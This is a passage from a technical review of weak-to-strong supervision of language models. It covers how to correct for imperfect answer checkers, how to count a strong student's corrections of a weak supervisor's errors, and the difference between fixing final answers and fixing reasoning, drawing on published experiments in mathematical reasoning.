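| Imperfect checker, α and β known exactly | ±3.5 points |
| Imperfect checker, rates estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong answers | ±5.5 points |
| People grade 200 random answers, no checker | ±6.8 points |

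The checker is barely worth using here. Lee and colleagues' result implies that, when the checker's two error rates are equal and the test is large, correcting its verdicts beats putting the same effort into direct human grading only if both rates are below about 15%. None of the seven judge models they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, was accurate enough for this, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

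The mix of right and wrong answers in the audit also affects how precise the corrected rate is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of pregnant participants in a health study tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the HIV test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of the uncertainty arises because the study that measured the HIV test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. Similarly, if the student nearly always fails a test, the audit for that test should include many wrong answers, because even a small false-accept rate could account for most of the student's apparent successes.

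The formula can also give impossible results. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that it often produces negative estimates for rare diseases. They also object to treating the error rates as known when they are estimated from data. Rogan and Gladen offered an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, but it is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In 10,000 simulated evaluations, it contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

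For net gain, the harder choice is whether to audit the checker once for both models or separately for each. With one shared audit of 200 answers, uncertainty about the checker adds only ±0.7 points to the margin of error on the ten-point gain, compared with ±6.4 points with a separate audit of 200 answers for each model. But a shared audit assumes that α and β are the same for both models. They differed in Fiedler's biology example, where the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, even further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Separate corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53 points.

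Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from each model's accuracy on its own hand-graded answers, then makes a limited adjustment for the difference between the checker's scores on those answers and on the full test. This correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. He recommends reporting J for each model, together with the difference and its uncertainty. A shared correction can still mislead when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models' J values weren't clearly different, it put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost tied.

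### Correcting the number of corrections

Adjusting the two models' accuracies for checker errors fixes the estimates of the net gain and the supervisor's error count, but not the estimate of how many errors the strong model corrects. Estimating that number requires a joint error matrix, which gives the probability of each pair of verdicts for each true combination of right and wrong answers. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces this approach in epidemiology to 1977. Later researchers extended it to matched pairs, which have the same structure as two models answering the same question. They also extended it to error rates that differ between groups.

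If the checker's mistakes are independent and its rates are the same for both models, inverting the matrix gives:

corrections = [(1 − α)(1 − β) × reported corrections + αβ × reported new errors − β(1 − α) × both accepted − α(1 − β) × both rejected] / (1 − α − β)²

The independent version of the example has 187 reported corrections, 99 reported new errors, 449 questions with both answers accepted and 265 with both rejected. Applying the formula to these counts gives 150 corrections, which is the true number.

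If the checker gives identical answers the same verdict, the formula gives 84 corrections, a worse estimate than the uncorrected 135. It also gives −16 new errors, and a negative count is a sign that the independence assumption has failed. In this example, the solution is to exclude the 650 questions with identical answers, which can't contain a correction, and apply the formula to the other 350. This gives 150 again.

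People can avoid the assumption by grading answers directly. If they graded both answers to a random 200 of the 1,000 questions and scaled up the number of corrections they found, they would get 150 ± 49. Sorting the questions by the checker's pair of verdicts and grading 50 from each of the four groups would give a more precise estimate for the same amount of grading. In the independent example, about 71% of the reported corrections are real, and most of the corrections the checker missed are among the questions where it rejected both answers. Multiplying each group's size by its share of real corrections and adding the results gives about 150 ± 30.

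Checking only the reported corrections would leave 132, because it removes the false ones but doesn't recover the 18 that the checker missed. The shares found in such an audit apply only to that supervisor, student and test, so another student would need a new audit.

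## Correcting the final answer and correcting the reasoning

A worked solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a student that fixes its weak supervisor's answer hasn't necessarily fixed the reasoning. The corrections counted so far are answer corrections, which depend only on the supervisor's and student's final answers. A reasoning correction occurs when the supervisor's reasoning is faulty and the student's is sound.

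Suppose a question asks for the total price of four tickets at £6 each with a single £3 booking fee. The right answer is £27, and a solution can fall into any of four cells:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27. Answer: 27 | 4 × 6 = 26; 26 + 3 = 27. Answer: 27 |
| **Wrong answer** | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27. Answer: 72 | 4 × 6 = 26; 26 + 3 = 29. Answer: 29 |

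In the top right cell, two mistakes cancel because the product is 2 too high and the sum is 2 too low. The bottom left cell contains only mistakes in stating the answer, so it is empty if the final line counts as a step.

If the supervisor's answer and reasoning are both wrong, a student that gets both right has corrected both, while a student that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning has corrected only the answer. If the supervisor reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning and the student reaches it through correct reasoning, the student has corrected the reasoning, but a comparison of final answers counts the question as "both right".

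### How often right answers hide faulty reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faulty reasoning behind right answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. In a "miracle step", the model jumps to the right result from working that doesn't support it.

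To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. The researchers consider memorisation a likely contributor, so some answer corrections may be remembered answers attached to reasoning that doesn't support them.

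Stronger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions that the Qwen model had only ever got right through faulty reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are for 2025 models on questions chosen to be tricky, so they are probably well above the rates on an ordinary test.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured exactly how often right answers come with invalid reasoning. They used computer-generated word problems, so a program could check every line of a model's trace (its written-out reasoning), including whether each step used the right quantities. They trained small models only on valid traces. On problems of the length seen in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training,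 31.6% of right answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces passed every check on form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Weak-to-strong studies focus on hard questions, where answer corrections and reasoning corrections are likely to differ most.

### Why steps can't be compared one by one

A researcher can't always find a corrected step by lining up the student's solution with the supervisor's, because sound solutions can differ in order, length and method. For example, a student could work out the ticket price as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3, which has no step corresponding to 4 × 6.

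Random Math's *problem 24* page gives two reference solutions to a contest question that reduces to finding the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The first solution adds the last digits of the ten powers to get 45, so the answer is 5. The second uses the fact that m¹⁰ and m² always end in the same digit, then applies the formula for a sum of squares to get 505, which also ends in 5. The two solutions share no intermediate results after the set-up.

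Matching answers don't imply matching reasoning either. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, a 2026 study of mathematical word problems, generated reasoning that could explain wrong answers given by simulated seventh-graders. For 52.6% of the questions, it found at least two paths to the same wrong answer. An answer of £29 for the tickets could come from 4 × 6 = 26 or from misreading the fee as £5. A strong model that repeats a weak supervisor's wrong answer may therefore have reached it through a different error.

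### Three definitions that avoid alignment

Under the simplest workable definition, a student corrects the supervisor's reasoning when the supervisor's solution contains a faulty step and the student's contains none. A researcher judges each solution separately.

Under a second definition, the student corrects an error if it avoids the supervisor's first faulty step. The first fault matters most because it is unclear whether later steps count as correct, for example when a model wrongly finds x = 2 and then does valid algebra with it. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in solutions, treats the correctness of such steps as debatable and requires only the earliest error. The first fault also often explains the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that early errors typically carry through to the end.

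The table applies both definitions to students whose supervisor wrote "4 × 6 = 26; 26 + 3 = 29".

| Student's solution | Answer corrected | No faulty step | Avoids the supervisor's first fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 28 | no | no | yes |
| 4 × 5 = 20; 20 + 7 = 27 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 × 6 = 26; 26 + 3 = 27 | yes | no | no |
| 4 × 6 = 26. No, 24; 24 + 3 = 27 | yes | disputed | disputed |

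Avoiding the first fault is a weak requirement. The students in the second and third rows avoid it but make new mistakes, which is the reasoning version of a changed error. A student can also avoid it by using another method or giving up after one line.

Requiring no faulty step is stricter, but the result depends on what counts as a fault. In the last row, the student makes a mistake, then notices and repairs it. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives a real example in which step 5 corrects a mistake in step 2. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lets annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues count them as faults. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also fail every step that builds on an earlier mistake.

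Long solutions are less likely to pass under the strict definition. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a fault, a ten-step solution is sound 82% of the time and a thirty-step solution 55%. A student that writes out more of its working could seem to reason worse than one that writes less.

Under the third definition, the student corrects an error if it continues correctly from the supervisor's partial solution. If the researcher cuts the solution off just before the first fault, the student has to take the next steps correctly. If the cut comes after "4 × 6 = 26", the student has to notice the mistake and undo it. This is the most direct test of whether a student can recognise a given error, but the student may handle someone else's working differently from its own. If only the final answer counts, a student that continues with "26 + 3 = 27" passes without correcting the mistake.

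The partial solution must also contain a real fault. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tried the reverse, giving weaker models traces that had led stronger ones to wrong answers. Some of the weaker models still reached the right answer, possibly because some traces had only formatting errors. The results suggest that other traces did mislead the weaker models.

The first definition is the best of the three for counting reasoning corrections, provided the researcher states the rules for harmless and repaired mistakes. The other two are more useful for finding out what happened to a particular error.

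### Where step labels come from

All three definitions need someone or something to judge steps. Expert annotation is the most trustworthy method but also the slowest. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, with three rounds of review. This took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

Language models can do the same job far more cheaply. When Pandit and colleagues compared 29 automatic judges with their experts, GPT-5 did best. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sound and faulty cases, was 90% for deciding whether a solution contained any fault but only 71% for locating the first one. This gap is another reason to prefer the no-faulty-step definition. Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to score steps got 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on the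 new problems. Both scores combine accuracy on sound and faulty solutions.

Newer judges are probably better. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to find faulty solutions, and a human inspector agreed that all 180 solutions the model flagged contained wrong steps. The model therefore raised few false alarms, but the inspection did not measure how many faults it missed.

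A third method has a model continue the solution several times from a step, instead of judging the step directly. The step counts as right if any continuation reaches the right final answer. A softer version uses the share of continuations that succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this estimates the chance of future success, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model makes eight attempts from a sound step, each with a 10% chance of success. All eight will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be marked wrong. If each attempt also has a 10% chance of recovering from a faulty step, that step has a 57% chance of being marked right.

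The labels therefore depend on the model that writes the continuations, which *SCAN* (2025) identifies as the main source of noise. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong continuing model label the same way. Using the student to write the continuations would be circular, because a student good at recovering from mistakes would make its supervisor's faulty steps look sound.

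Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training step scorers on each and testing them on *ProcessBench*. Sampled continuations gave a score of 40.1, a model judge 46.5 and human labels 56.5, even though the human set was less than a third the size of the others. When they kept only solutions on which the continuations and the model judge agreed where the error was, about 40% of the data remained. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on pseudo-labels still did very poorly at locating errors, and that step annotations remained particularly important for this task.

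Step scorers are least reliable on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which is where correcting the answer differs from correcting the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 scorers on such solutions. Nine found the error in less than 40% of cases on average, and the best two, which Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves, found it in 54% and 58%. Suppose a student model corrects 150 answers, but 30 of the corrected solutions have faulty reasoning. A scorer that catches 40% of those faults and raises no false alarms would count 138 solutions as sound instead of 120.

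### Training on a weak reasoner's solutions

Yuan and colleagues provide the most detailed test of weak supervision with full solutions. Their supervisors were Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every problem in a set of harder competition mathematics, and a larger Qwen2.5 student trained on all of that supervisor's solutions. The researchers also trained some students on only the solutions with correct final answers and others on only those with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, four in mathematics or quantitative science and one in general science.

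| Student and supervisor | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained on all solutions | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Math), 1.5B | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B, 7B | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B, 14B | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers improved by 13 to 17 points, which is 65% to 83% of the gain from solutions with right final answers. According to the paper's text, the 7-billion-parameter student did better with only the wrong-answer solutions than with the full set of solutions, but the paper's results table shows the opposite.

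The paper's headline figure is that weak supervision recovered about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter student recovered 94% of the gap between its 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor and the ceiling when it was trained only on solutions with correct answers, and selecting those solutions requires the true answers. When it was trained on all the solutions, it recovered 58%.

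The 14-billion-parameter student shows why improvement should not be mistaken for correction. Training on all the solutions raised its score by 14 points, yet it finished half a point behind its supervisor. On average it made slightly more new errors than answer corrections. Its supervisor, though smaller, had been far more accurate than the untrained student, so much of the improvement may have been catching up.

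The way a supervisor wrote its solutions mattered more than its size. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 71.2% on MATH500 with solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, and 67.2% with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model that hadn't had the reinforcement learning.

### A repaired calculation with a broken set-up

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the effect with the contest question described above. The goal is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, where each set contains the one before it and all are subsets of {1, 2, …, 10}. For a sequence of n sets, each of the ten elements can first appear in any of the n sets or in none, so there are (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences. Summing over n from 1 to 10 gives 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰.

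The weak supervisor found this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0. The untrained student used 3¹⁰ and answered 9. After training on weak solutions, the student wrote a long, numbered solution, gave the last digit of 5¹⁰ correctly and answered 5. Yuan and colleagues say the student kept the supervisor's structured reasoning while correcting its computational errors.

The student repaired that calculation but introduced an error in the set-up. It assumed that every sequence starts with the empty set, which the question doesn't require, so it added 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + … + 10¹⁰. The correct sum has 11¹⁰ instead of 1¹⁰, but both terms end in 1, so the two sums have the same last digit. Such a coincidence isn't very surprising when there are only ten possible answers.

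Here the student corrected the answer but not the reasoning. Under the first-fault definition, it succeeds if the supervisor's first fault is the slip with 5¹⁰. That is debatable, because the supervisor had earlier stated the condition on the sets backwards, and a strict annotator would mark that harmless mistake as the first fault. Under the no-faulty-step definition, the student clearly fails. The copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning used the right sum and reached 5 by sound reasoning.

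### Correcting errors or learning a format

On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor gave wrong final answers to 205 of the 500 problems. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on all of the supervisor's solutions answered 61 more problems correctly than the supervisor did, so it must have corrected at least 61 of those wrong answers. But the student may have done this by learning to work step by step, without learning anything about the supervisor's mistakes.

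Several results favour this explanation. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and trained students on either the solutions with right answers or those with wrong answers. Training on wrong-answer solutions gave 94.7% of the improvement on mathematics benchmarks that training on right-answer solutions gave. This comparison is cleaner than that of Yuan and colleagues, who had only one solution per problem, so their right-answer and wrong-answer sets contained entirely different problems.

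Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems they had trained on. One student's accuracy rose by 21.5 points after training only on wrong-answer solutions to those problems, compared with 23.3 points after training on right-answer ones, so it had not just memorised the wrong answers. Other students improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve, so new facts are unlikely to explain their gains. The solutions in these experiments came from a fully trained model, often one more capable than the student was before training. The experiments therefore show what students learn from flawed solutions, not how many of a weaker model's errors they correct.

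*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) separated the effects of content and structure more directly. Wrong answers and altered digits in the training solutions did little harm to the student models, but the students did much worse when the researchers inserted, deleted or shuffled whole steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers a different explanation, that students learn best from text close to what they would write. In that study, model-written solutions with wrong answers sometimes worked better as training data than correct solutions written by people.

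Format can't explain everything, because in all three of Yuan and colleagues' pairs, solutions with right answers worked better than those with wrong answers, by 3 to 7 points. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces belonging to unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly short ones. On longer problems they scored about 17%, barely above the 15% they could get by always answering zero.

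Yuan and colleagues' results most likely mean that students mainly learned to lay out their reasoning, which let them use knowledge they already had. Researchers could test this directly by training a second copy of the student on step-by-step solutions to problems it could already solve. They would then label the steps in both students' solutions to the problems the supervisor got wrong. If both students made about as many reasoning corrections, learning the format would be enough to explain them. Any extra corrections by the weakly supervised student would be evidence that it had learned something more from its supervisor's solutions.

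## Experiments on mathematical reasoning and free-form generation

Researchers who test weak supervision on free-form answers usually report accuracies, so readers have to infer how many of the supervisor's errors the student corrected. Depending on the accuracies, the possible correction rates can span a few percentage points or almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

### An early test with Llama 2

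Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, applied the design of Burns and colleagues to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The student was Llama2-70b, and the weak supervisors were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. In naive training, the student learns from all the supervisor's worked solutions, right or wrong.

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the naively trained student answered 29.0% of GSM8K test questions correctly, compared with 25.2% for the supervisor. On MATH, the student scored 10.0% and the supervisor 11.6%. The published PGR figures imply strong ceilings of about 72% on GSM8K and 17.8% on MATH, so naive training recovered 8% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on GSM8K and widened the gap on MATH.

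On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, these accuracies correspond to 332 right answers for the supervisor and 383 for the student. The bounds for free-form answers imply that the student made at least 51 corrections (the net gain) and at most 383 (all of its right answers). The supervisor made 987 errors, so the correction rate is between 5% and 39%. It is 5% if the student kept all 332 of the supervisor's right answers and 39% if it kept none. On MATH, the student corrected between 0% and 11% of the supervisor's errors and made at least 8 new ones.

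The table gives the same calculation for all three supervisors on GSM8K, along with the best students from the first stage of Yang and colleagues' method.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Naive student | Possible correction rate | Best first-stage student | Possible correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 5–39% | 60.1% | 47–80% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 13–64% | 63.8% | 45–96% |
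| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 4–100% | 68.4% | 22–100% |

With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the two ranges don't overlap, so the better method certainly corrected more errors than naive training. The accuracies aren't enough to tell whether this also holds for the other two supervisors. They answered more questions correctly, so there are more questions that the student could newly get wrong, and those new errors can offset its corrections in the overall accuracy.

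### Keeping only the questions on which both models agree

Yang and colleagues reasoned that two different models are unlikely to reach the same answer to an open question unless it is right. They prompted the untrained student with four of the supervisor's solutions, unchecked, as examples and had it solve every training question. They kept a question only if the student's final answer matched the supervisor's, a filter they call final answer consistency. They finetuned students on the supervisor's solutions to these questions, on the student's own solutions, or on both. On GSM8K they repeated the procedure once, using solutions from the newly trained students. The 60.1% result came from a student trained on the strong model's solutions.

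The filter greatly improved the GSM8K labels. Of the answers on which Gemma-2b and the student agreed, 88% were right, although Gemma-2b was right on only about a quarter of the test questions. (GPT-4o found flawless reasoning in just 73% of Gemma's filtered solutions, so some of the right answers came with faulty steps.)

However, the untrained student already scored 56.5% with the four example solutions in its prompt, so most of the 60.1% was there before training. Naive training therefore lowered its score by 27 points, and the best first-stage method raised it by less than 4. When Yang and colleagues chose the examples more carefully, the untrained student scored 64.1% and filtered training raised this to 64.8%. Compared with the student's zero-shot accuracy of 12% to 18%, the same method would seem to have added more than 40 points.

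Filtering the student's own solutions by Gemma-2b's answers added little. The student reached 58.6% when finetuned on all of its own prompted solutions and 59.2% in the first round when finetuned only on those that agreed with Gemma-2b, a difference of eight questions. The filter added 2.6 points with Llama2-7b and 3.1 with Mistral-7b, so the more accurate supervisors were more useful. The filter helped far more when the student trained on Gemma-2b's solutions, raising accuracy from 29.0% to 42.9% by removing most of the wrong solutions.

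Filtering by agreement also removes every question on which the student could already correct its supervisor. Take the free-form example with 1,000 questions and 150 corrections, and suppose its counts describe the untrained student's answers to the training questions:

| Before training | Questions | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | kept |
| Correction | 150 | removed |
| New error | 50 | removed |
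| Copied error (same wrong answer) | 100 | kept |
| Changed error (different wrong answers) | 150 | removed |

Label accuracy rises from 60% to about 85%, but the filter discards all 150 corrections, because every correction is a disagreement with the supervisor. It also discards the 50 questions that only the supervisor got right, whose labels could have taught the student something. The remaining wrong labels match the student's own answers, so the student is least likely to depart from them.

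A student trained on filtered data has seen few wrong labels that conflict with its own answers, so its corrections on the test show what it can do when such labels are mostly absent. The test itself must remain unfiltered, because on questions that pass the filter the untrained student's correction rate is zero by construction, however capable it is.

Few difficult problems pass the filter. Only 448 of the 6,000 MATH training questions passed with Gemma-2b as supervisor, and 584 with Mistral-7b. To have enough training data for these two supervisors, Yang and colleagues had to add randomly chosen questions on which the models disagreed. Gemma-2b had solved 644 of the 6,000 correctly, so the filter removed at least 196 of its correct answers. Agreement between the models was also weaker evidence that an answer was correct. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, only 46% of the answers that passed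 the filter were correct, and the rest were errors that both models made.

### Using the supervisor's mistakes as examples to avoid

The second stage reintroduces the disagreements. A student trained on both sets of filtered solutions answers each training question ten times. If at least six answers agree, the method treats that answer as correct. When the supervisor gave the same answer, the supervisor's solution is the preferred response in a pair and one of the student's minority answers is the rejected response. When the supervisor gave a different answer, the supervisor's solution is rejected and a solution from the student's majority is preferred. The student then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant called ORPO, both of which make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

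In one of the paper's examples, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak supervisor's answer of 15 leaves out the doubling, while the student's majority answer of 25 is correct, so training on this pair reinforces a correction. But the method favors the student's answer in every confident disagreement, so it also reinforces new errors, where the supervisor was right, and changed errors, where both were wrong.

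On GSM8K the gains outweighed the losses. DPO raised accuracy from 56.0% to 64.5% with Gemma-2b as supervisor, and from 62.6% to 66.2% with Llama2-7b. When both solutions in each pair came from the student instead of one coming from Llama2-7b, accuracy was 62.4%. This 3.8-point gap, about 50 questions, is the paper's best evidence that the supervisor's solutions were useful in themselves. The student may have learned to avoid specific mistakes, or only to prefer its own way of writing solutions over the supervisor's.

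On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2. Students trained with ORPO scored above the strong ceiling on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels, which make up 262 of the 500 test problems. Yang and colleagues take this as support for learning from incorrect solutions. Across all levels, though, the students scored 15% to 17%, below the implied ceiling of 17.8%, so they must have done worse than the ceiling model on the easier problems. The ceiling model had learned only by imitating correct solutions. Giving it a preference stage too would show whether weak supervision or the extra stage explains the students' higher scores on the hardest problems.

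Yang and colleagues also tested newer models on OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems from several subjects, excluding the code generation problems. Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b. On 313 test questions, the supervisor got 37 right (11.8%), the naive student 39 (12.5%) and the student trained with the full two-stage method 49 (15.7%). The two-stage student therefore corrected between 12 and 49 of its supervisor's 276 errors, or 4% to 18%.

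We also need the missing counts to judge whether this improvement could be luck. McNemar's test, the standard test for two sets of answers to the same questions, compares only corrections and new errors. If the student made 12 corrections and no new errors, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,000 tries. If it made 49 corrections and 37 new errors, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Yang and colleagues report accuracy, PGR and the quality of the filtered training data, but not corrections or agreement on the test questions.

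### Filtering by the supervisor's consistency

A filter can also rely on the supervisor alone. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten solutions to each question from the supervisor, used the most common answer as the weak label, and kept the question if that answer's share reached a threshold. This filter doesn't use the student's answers, so it can keep a question on which the student's answer would differ from the weak label. It also keeps any wrong answer that the supervisor gives consistently.

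Stricter thresholds produced more accurate labels but left easier questions. On MATH's five-level scale, average difficulty fell from 3.48 without filtering to 2.66 when all ten samples had to agree. The share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Student accuracy rose at first as the threshold increased, then fell. A weak supervisor makes most of its errors on hard questions, so a student trained mainly on easy ones may be least prepared to correct those errors.

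To restore the hard questions, Shi and colleagues had the finetuned student answer those the filter had discarded because their weak labels were uncertain. They added its consistent answers to the training set and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on everything. On GSM8K, adding only the consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while adding all of the student's answers left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points.

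With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B, the full method raised PGR on GSM8K from the naive student's 7% to 120%. The underlying differences are small, because the supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling 80.4%, a gap of 73 questions. The naive student, at 75.2%, beat its supervisor by 5 questions, and the final student, at 81.5%, beat the ceiling by 15. The naive student's accuracy is compatible with a correction rate anywhere from 2% to 100%, while the final student's implies a rate of at least 27%.

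A student can also appear to beat the ceiling more easily on a small test. After the first stage, Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek student scored 21.2% on 500 MATH problems, above the ceiling's 19.6%. On 5,000 problems, it scored 19.96%, below the ceiling's 20.12%. The student from the full method still beat the ceiling on the larger test, but its lead shrank from more than two points to less than one.

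Shi and colleagues also tested short final answers without working. On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 14.6% and the student trained on its answers scored 13.6%, against a ceiling of 30.9%. They suggest that worked solutions let a student check intermediate steps and learn to break problems down, while a student given only a wrong answer learns just the mistake. Another possible explanation is that the student learned to answer without working, which would lower its accuracy even if every label were right. The low ceiling supports this. The study reports accuracy, PGR and label accuracy, but doesn't count corrections.

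### Reinforcement learning with weak labels

Finetuning makes a student imitate the supervisor's whole solution. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions, and the weak label only determines which ones earn a reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the weak label is wrong and none of the sampled solutions reaches the same wrong answer, they all score zero and the question has no effect on training.

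The student is therefore less likely to learn a label's mistake when there are many possible wrong answers. If it has a 1% chance of giving the label's wrong answer, there is a 92% chance that none of eight samples will match it. If the student's chance is 10%, the chance of no match falls to 43%, and any match will lead training to reinforce the mistake. In a yes-or-no task, at least one of an unsure student's samples would match the wrong label in almost every group.

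Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used GRPO to train students on weak labels for difficult mathematics problems. They also trained a small network, the trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its answers was right. They trained this network on MATH problems with known answers, then used it to score the supervisor's answers to a different set, Omni-MATH. The students trained on the labels it scored highest and were tested on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers. The supervisor, Qwen3-1.7B, answered only 4.3% of the test correctly.

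| | Untrained | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B accuracy | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Possible correction rate | 7–11% | 16–20% | 19–23% | 19–24% |
| Qwen3-8B accuracy | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Possible correction rate | 15–20% | 23–27% | 23–28% | 24–29% |

Here accuracies alone determine the correction rate to within about five points, because the supervisor has so few right answers for the student to get wrong. The ranges for untrained and weakly trained students don't overlap, so both students corrected more of the supervisor's errors after training. The labels may not account for all of this improvement, since Qwen models have improved at mathematics even with random rewards. The advantage of trusted labels over randomly chosen ones is a safer measure of what better labels added. It was 2.4 points for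 the smaller student and 0.6 for the larger.

Both students came close to the ones trained on true labels, even though about 31% of the trusted labels were still wrong. This is less surprising under GRPO than it would be if the students had imitated the supervisor's solutions, because under GRPO a wrong label does no harm when no sample matches it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by "recovery", which starts from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. With trusted labels, the 4-billion-parameter student's recovery was 92.5%, while its PGR would be 95%. Before training, recovery is zero by definition, but PGR is already 36% for the smaller student and 63% for the larger. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report accuracy, recovery and the share of selected labels that were right, and readers can derive only the bounds above from these figures.

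In reinforcement learning, a filter for difficulty can also act as a filter for agreement. *SwS* (2025) generates new problems in areas where a student is weak, and in one experiment a generally less accurate teacher supplied the reference answers. A difficulty filter then removed problems on which the student consistently disagreed with the teacher. Few wrong labels remained, because the student rarely gave the same wrong answer as the teacher, and training on the remaining problems improved the student further. But a student can also disagree consistently because it is right and the teacher is wrong, or because the teacher has solved a problem the student can't. The filter removes both kinds of problem, so it discards the student's most reliable corrections along with the problems on which it most needs help. The gain in accuracy doesn't measure how many of either were lost.

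Errors can come from the checker as well as the weak label, so a right answer may go unrewarded even when the reference is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker for mathematics and has a small language model review the answers it rejects. The method uses these reviews to estimate the checker's false-reject rate and adjust the training updates. The paper compares this method with training on uncorrected rewards using single-sample accuracy. The nearest equivalent to a correction would be a question that the student learned to answer correctly even though the checker wrongly rejected its answers during training. Counting those would require separate results for the affected questions.

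### Supervisors that evaluate or provide a contrast

In *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* (2025), the student writes the solutions and the weak teacher only evaluates them. The paper argues that ordinary weak supervision implicitly pulls the student towards the weak model's distribution of answers, causing it to overfit to that model's mistakes. The paper's method, Eve, instead keeps the student close to the distribution it started with.

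The standard formula for this kind of training shows why the starting point matters. The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)
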